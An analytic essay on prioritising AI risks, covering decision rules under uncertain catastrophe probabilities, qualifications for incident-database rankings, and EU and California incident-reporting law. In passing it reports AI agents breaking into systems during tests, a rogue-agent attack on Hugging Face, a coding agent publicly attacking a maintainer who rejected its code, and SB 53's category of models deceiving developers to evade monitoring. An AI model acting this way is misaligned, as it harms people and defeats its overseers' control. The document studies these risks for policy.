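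Two experts can give the same probability of an AI catastrophe while knowing very different amounts about it. One might say 25% because the evidence supports catastrophe with a weight of 0.25 and no catastrophe with a weight of 0.75. The other might say 25% because the weights are 0.001 and 0.003, which are in the same ratio, and the remaining 0.996 is ignorance. A government that hears from the second expert might want to pay for more research. But it can't rank risks by plausibility alone, since almost any disaster is plausible to someone who knows almost nothing about it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes assessments that report the "strength of knowledge" behind a probability, so that decision makers can judge whether to act or gather more data.

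### One comparison under different decision rules

Suppose a frequent harm costs $1 billion every year and an unprecedented disaster would cost $1 trillion. Their expected annual losses are equal if the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, because 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. Four experts put that chance at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, which gives expected annual losses of $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. The table shows which risk comes first under each of three rules.

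| Rule | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | frequent harm | frequent harm | equal | disaster |
| Expected loss, with the disaster's harm counted ten times | frequent harm | equal | disaster | disaster |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome | disaster | disaster | disaster | disaster |

If the government can't tell which expert is right, it could combine the four estimates, but the ranking then depends on the kind of average it uses. The ordinary average is 0.28%, which gives the disaster an expected loss of $2.8 billion and ranks it above the frequent harm. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the estimates' product, is 0.032%. That lowers the expected loss to $320 million and reverses the ranking.

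The ordinary average is correct for expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right. But 90% of that average comes from the expert who said 1%. Without that estimate, the average falls to 0.037% and the frequent harm ranks first again. The government would learn more by examining that expert's reasons than by choosing a formula.

#### Extra weight for irreversible harm

The second row of the table multiplies the disaster's harm by ten, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.01%. One reason to give this harm extra weight is that people can't learn from some mistakes. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity would have no chance to build better safeguards after an existential catastrophe. Some researchers therefore give priority to preventing unlikely extreme events alongside work on current harms.

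However, the factor of ten is arbitrary, and financial losses are often reversible. Economists usually derive the extra weight from the idea that a dollar matters more to people who have less, and they commonly measure wellbeing by the logarithm of income. For a world economy of $100 trillion, a $1 trillion loss is only 1% of income, and the break-even probability stays at almost exactly 0.1%. For a country that earns $2 trillion a year, the same loss is half its income, and the break-even probability drops to about 0.07%. This change is modest, so a much larger weight would need another justification, such as deaths or the permanent loss of political freedom.

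#### Precaution

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reserve strict precaution for ruin, which they define as irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks and want those who would create them to prove they are safe. They stress that small risks accumulate when people keep taking them. A 0.1% chance of ruin each year becomes a 63% chance of at least one occurrence over 1,000 years.

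The world could recover from a $1 trillion loss, so the loss isn't ruin in this sense and their principle doesn't apply to it. If the disaster were human extinction, they would presumably give it top priority at all four probability estimates, since even 0.001% a year is not proof of safety.

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Stopping AI development might prevent a disaster, but it might also prevent a new medicine or a defence against a pandemic. He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs and new risks of the precautions.

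The rule in the table's last row is even less selective. It would rank the disaster above a certain loss of $1 billion even if the disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening, and so an expected loss of $1. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can demand anything by claiming that a refusal might have terrible enough consequences. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities have some basis, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

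#### Fat tails

The size of a disaster can be as uncertain as its probability. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this uncertainty can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. In his model, an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. If the probability of losses shrinks too slowly as they near that extreme, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount for a little protection. Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, but an analyst can get a finite answer only by setting a limit, for instance by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends heavily on that limit. He named runaway computer systems among the few dangers that might be comparable with climate change.

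Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the result holds only under special assumptions about both the probabilities and people's preferences. If the tail is somewhat thinner, or if an extra unit of consumption has limited value even in the worst case, the infinity disappears and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again.

Nordhaus is right that the tail doesn't automatically outweigh everything else, but it can still change a finite calculation. If there is a 1% chance that the disaster costs $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, its average cost is $1.99 trillion, and the break-even probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%. Uncertainty about the disaster's probability matters far more in this case, because the estimates span a thousandfold range, from 0.001% to 1%.

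### Cost, tractability and neglect

These rules compare whole risks, but a government has to choose between actions. Suppose it has $50 million for one of three measures. The first would cut the frequent harm by 10% for a year, and the second would cut the chance of the disaster by 5% of its current level. The third, better security and monitoring at AI companies, would cut the frequent harm by 6% and the chance of the disaster by 4%. The table shows the expected savings under three of the experts' estimates.

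| Measure | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the frequent harm | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Against the disaster | $0.5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Against both | $60.4 million | $100 million | $460 million |

The measure against both risks always saves at most $40 million less than the best alternative. Choosing the measure against the frequent harm could mean missing $400 million in savings, and choosing the one against the disaster could mean missing almost $100 million. The combined measure is therefore a safe choice for a government that doesn't know which expert to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend this kind of policy, since it helps even if the chance of disaster is negligible.

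Saeri and colleagues note that a single AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons. Filters on its outputs or better protection against theft could therefore reduce several risks at once. Price recommends working on short-term and long-term risks together, partly because decisions about AI now may limit what people can do later. But many measures serve only one purpose. For example, a bank's warning about cloned voices doesn't reduce the risk of an AI agent escaping its developer's control.

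The choice also depends on how much others have neglected a risk. In the earlier example, banks had already made the easiest reductions in fraud. With the figures above, the measure against the disaster saves more than the one against the frequent harm if the chance of disaster is above 0.2% a year. If another $50 million reduced the frequent harm by only 2%, that threshold would drop to 0.04%.

Tractability, meaning how much a measure would reduce the risk, is the most difficult input, and a probability of disaster doesn't show it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay comments that analysts can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, then estimate how much a deflection mission would change it. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Unless forecasters state which safety work they assume,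 a high probability could mean that more money would help a great deal or that nothing would help.

Some measures also have drawbacks beyond the money spent on them. Slowing AI development, for example, would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk.

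### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument in two steps. First, talking about catastrophe increases hype and investment, gives technology executives and their companies too much influence over the debate, and turns politicians' attention to the future. Second, these effects distract people from present harms.

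They find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the boom in investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the growing worry. Even if the talk did attract investment, some of that money could go towards fixing current problems. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but finding no evidence that such talk distracts from current problems is weaker support than evidence that it doesn't.

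*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants saw five news headlines about existential risks from AI. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms, headlines about benefits, or no headlines. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

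Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines had mixed effects on views of immediate harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive. In that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

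This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about governments and funders. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, while governments and funders have to divide limited time and money between them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test this, researchers would need to compare how public bodies and funders divided their budgets and staff before and after taking up catastrophic risks, and find out whether the resources for those risks came from work on present harms or from elsewhere.

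## How should a ranking built from incident data be qualified?

Many people who use an incident ranking will only ever see one sentence from it. Suppose a report prints this invented example:

> Fraud is the greatest AI risk, with 27% of incidents.

The percentage comes from dividing the 329 incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's fraud category by a total of about 1,217, which the initiative's other figures imply. Those numbers fall far short of supporting everything in the sentence.

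### Rewriting the sentence

The ranking should first be described as one of recorded incidents, not risks, because readers will otherwise take the largest count for the largest danger. Even MIT's own overview page refers to "risks reported in 2025" when it means incidents. The label "fraud" is also too narrow, because the full category, "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", includes plagiarism and faked sexual images. A finance ministry therefore shouldn't assume that all 329 cases were financial crimes.

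Next, the sentence should name the database, the date and the rule for including an event. The date matters because the shares change quickly. In January 2025, Rao and colleagues' classification of the same database put fraud's share at only 15%. Stating the inclusion rule prevents readers from assuming that a harm missing from the database does not occur.

With these changes, the sentence reads:

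> "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" was the largest category in the AI Incident Database in August 2026, with about 27% of incidents. The database collects publicly reported events, mostly from the news, in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

This sentence is accurate, but readers could misread it, for example by taking 27% as a sign of how likely they are to be defrauded. Giving a rate would prevent that, but nobody knows how many people fraudsters try to deceive with AI, so the sentence should say that exposure is unknown.

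Readers might also assume the incidents were about equally serious, so a report should print the number of incidents at each severity level beside the total count, without blending the two into one score. The tracker makes this fairly easy because users can filter its chart to show only severe or catastrophic incidents. An author who doesn't break down the count should at least say that it includes incidents of every severity.

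The order of the ranking may depend on the analyst's choices. In RiskNet, a large collection of news reports, fraud comes third with about 12%. An analyst who weights incidents by severity should try both a small and a large multiple between severity levels and report which categories change rank. An analyst who has tried only one set of weights should say so.

The report should disclose that a language model assigned the categories. MIT plans to relabel the whole database with a different model, so fraud's share could change without any new incidents. A reader who doesn't know this might attribute the change to better policing. In MIT's small pilot, the most consistent model gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, and the least consistent 69%, averaged over five kinds of label.

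Labelling errors probably affect the percentage more than the ranking. If a tenth of the 329 incidents belonged in various other categories, about 296 would remain, or 24%, which is still more than the roughly 268 incidents in the entire second-largest domain.

Human labels would also need a warning. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

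The full version is now:

In August 2026, "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" was the largest category in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, with about 27% of roughly 1,217 incidents. The tracker uses a language model to categorize incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported events, mostly from the news, in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. These figures do not show which AI risk is greatest, because the count includes incidents of every severity and the number of people exposed is unknown. In RiskNet, another collection of news reports, the same category came third, with about 12%.

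Few newspapers would print all of these qualifications, so the headline has to be accurate on its own, for example "Fraud and manipulation lead recorded AI incidents".

### What a zero means

A category can have a count of zero for several reasons, and a ranking should give the reason instead of just printing the number:

- The event has never happened. Human extinction is an example.
- The event happened, but the database's rules exclude it. AIID normally leaves out errors that stay inside testing.
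- The harm builds up gradually, like most environmental damage, so there is no single event to record.
- The classifier put the incident in another category, as it might if a race between companies led to an accident.

The label "not observed" fits only the first. The others could be labelled "outside the database's rules", "no single event to record" and "probably filed elsewhere".

A risk with no recorded incidents should not be labelled "low", because that is a judgement about probability, which a zero count doesn't provide. If experts think the probability is low, the report can give their estimate and name them. It can also give an upper limit from the rule of three, but it shouldn't sort risks by that limit.

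### A second list for what has not happened

Unprecedented risks should go in a separate list that gives the basis and range of each estimate. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) makes a similar distinction, defining incidents and disasters by actual harm and hazards by potential harm. The table shows what such a list might look like, using estimates from the Delphi panel and the 2022 forecasting tournament.

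| Risk and period | Main harm | Basis and range of estimates | Precursors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons by the end of 2030 | Not observed | Expert panel, late 2025: average 21.0%, 95% interval 15.1–27.5% | Large-scale cyberattack with Claude Code, disclosed in November 2025 |
| Catastrophe from misaligned AI by the end of 2030 | Not observed | Expert panel, late 2025: average about 17% | Break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 |
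| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Not observed | Forecasting tournament, 2022: median 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts | The same break-ins, though the link is much weaker |

A published version would need notes on what each number means. The panel counted disasters far smaller than extinction as catastrophes, so the first two rows aren't comparable with the third. The notes should also explain that the interval describes the panel's average, not the spread of individual answers, and that some panellists may have added up many small losses.

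Precursors have a separate column because they would mislead readers in either of the others. In a list of harms, the attack on Hugging Face might be one entry beside 329 frauds. But if the report counted it as an instance of the catastrophe, readers would think the catastrophe had already begun. Where researchers know how many tests they ran, as AISI did, the report should include that number.

#### Does the list let speculation in?

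Hypothetical disasters are easy to invent, and putting them in a table makes them look official. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that preventing harm requires a better understanding of how it comes about in practice rather than in theory. A list of harms that have never happened seems to rely on theory instead.

The second list should have an admission rule too. Each entry should describe a specific outcome, a period and a threshold of harm, and have a published estimate or model that others can criticise. If estimates conflict, the list should include the lowest and highest credible ones. An entry without a defensible estimate could be marked "no agreed estimate", which would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such numbers.

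This would still involve speculation, because somebody has to decide which estimates are credible. People may also copy the 17% without the notes. But leaving the risk out would suggest, with even less explanation, that it is zero or not worth mentioning.

#### Does the list make these risks look secondary?

The opposite objection is that busy readers stop after the first table. A minister who sees fraud at the top of page one and human extinction in an appendix will conclude that fraud is the higher priority.

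This is the more serious problem, because an admission rule can't fix it. The publisher can reduce it by putting both lists on the same page, calling them "observed" and "not observed" instead of first and second, and mentioning both in the summary. It could also test whether the separation changes officials' priorities by showing them different layouts and asking which risks they would fund.

Merging a ranking by share of recorded incidents with one by probability of catastrophe would produce a meaningless order, because the two measures have no common unit. An analyst could convert both into expected loss, but the result would no longer be an incident ranking and would need a different justification.

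### How the MIT tracker's caveats compare

The tracker already meets part of this standard. It names its source, links to AIID's explanation of what counts as an incident, shows severity in a separate view and discloses that it uses a language model. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that reporting is voluntary, that there is some sampling bias and that readers should treat trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them.

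These warnings cover the quality of the data but not exposure, so a reader could still mistake a rising share for a rising danger to each person. They also don't cover risks that have no incidents. The page with the domain shares repeats none of the warnings, although people are most likely to quote a ranking from that page.

The warnings on different pages can also seem inconsistent. One page describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two human experts. The main page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, says the researchers have not yet completed a systematic validation study. Both statements can be true because the comparison comes from MIT's small pilot, but readers need to see these facts together.

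### Harms that the severity scales miss

A ranking can follow all these rules and still understate a poorly defined harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such gaps in definition. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation and two for a lower level of alert, while three needed no response.

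The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the cyberattack that used Claude Code. They worked less well for the sexualised images that Grok produced and for psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither case reached level 4, "severe", in any category of harm, although both reached level 3 in several. The scale had no suitable descriptions for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and no way to add up harm across categories.

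Gomez and colleagues aren't entirely clear on this point. They also report that both cases passed a test requiring level 4 once assessors grouped the individual events. Either way, anyone who rated the events one at a time would have missed how serious they were.

They found these gaps for manipulation and psychological harm but don't report the same gap for loss of control. Their example for loss of control was an AI coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The incident received an alert, even though the criteria call for immediate escalation when a developer loses control. The result therefore depends on what counts as losing control, which is hard to judge here because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

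Gomez and colleagues trace such problems to the fact that a threshold requires a defined harm, which in turn requires data that somebody holds. Where definitions are missing, people set thresholds for the harms they can already measure. Companies' own figures illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI counts ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, about 500,000 a week, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, which it found to be severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The two measures overlap, but no one can add them together or use them to rank the companies.

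Some harms, called "standing conditions", continue at a low level across a large population without a clear beginning or end. One proposal for tracking them comes from banking, where firms compare fraud losses against a baseline and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An incident ranking could likewise show the share of users affected, and how it has changed, instead of a count of news stories.

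The study is small, and the researchers tested their own criteria on cases they had chosen. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. Still, one example is enough to show that a scale does not cover a type of harm, and the researchers found two such examples.

### What the EU and California make reportable

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps in news-based databases, but the two best-known laws cover a narrow range of events.

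In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, which must notify the European Commission. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 73*. According to the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an incident is serious if it leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
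- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss doesn't qualify unless it involves such a breach. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover that duty.

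California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
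- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed, so the law covers just one kind of near miss. It also uses "loss of control" without defining it.

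| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Near misses | Generally not covered | Only deception of the developer |
| Publication | Article 73 requires none | Reports exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

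The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. California's government said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the EU law, but that similar incidents in future may not be. If both assessments are right, the most serious known precursor to loss of control would appear in a ranking based on official EU reports but not in one based on California's.

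### What mandatory reporting could add

Developers can see many events that journalists can't, but Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have the least incentive to report them. That is a good argument for requiring developers to report these events.

Public records may be missing many incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators that more than 80 had occurred. If so, the public knew of about a third at most. No court has tested these claims, and not all 80 were successful attacks. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.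 If that is true, other labs may also have unpublished cases, and a ranking of companies by public incidents would mostly make the ones that disclose more look worse.

OpenAI has asked California to widen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would reveal more precursors if developers also had to report what they found.

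Mandatory reports would add much less information about the category at the top of the tracker. A voice-cloning scam that costs a family its savings falls far below California's thresholds, and the tool behind it would probably not be a high-risk system under EU law. Official reports alone also won't provide incident rates. California's reporting form has to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not how many people used the model or for how long.

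Confidentiality is the other limit. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where developers and the public can report incidents, but outsiders will see only the yearly summary. The state has good reasons for some secrecy, since a detailed report could help an attacker. It could still publish the number of incidents of each kind, the number of near misses and how much the systems were used, without naming a company. Anyone who adds these official cases to a news-based count should mark the year they were added, or the change in method will look like a sudden rise in harm.

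SB 53 may be more useful for the list of unobserved risks. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, although they may redact sensitive parts. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that a main aim of the law is to produce evidence for future policy, and they want government bodies to be able to verify companies' claims. Without such checks, the list of unobserved risks would be based partly on developers' opinions of their own products.

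### How much weight a ranking can bear

How much qualification a ranking needs depends on its use. An engineer repairing a chatbot can learn a lot from ten similar failures, even if a database missed a thousand others. The main obstacle is that many entries don't identify the product. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

If an inspectorate sends all its staff to the sectors with the most incidents, it will find more incidents there, and the next ranking will seem to confirm the choice. Inspecting some organisations at random would reduce this problem. A government that sets national priorities also has to consider harms that no inspector could have found yet.

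| Use | Weight an incident ranking can bear | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a product | Considerable, if the incidents involve that product or a similar one | The company's own logs, and tests for failures that nobody has reported |
| Allocating an inspectorate | Moderate, as a minimum estimate of known harm | Exposure in each sector, complaints data and some random inspections |
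| Setting national priorities | Little on its own | The list of unobserved risks, estimates of total harm, and the cost and effect of each measure |
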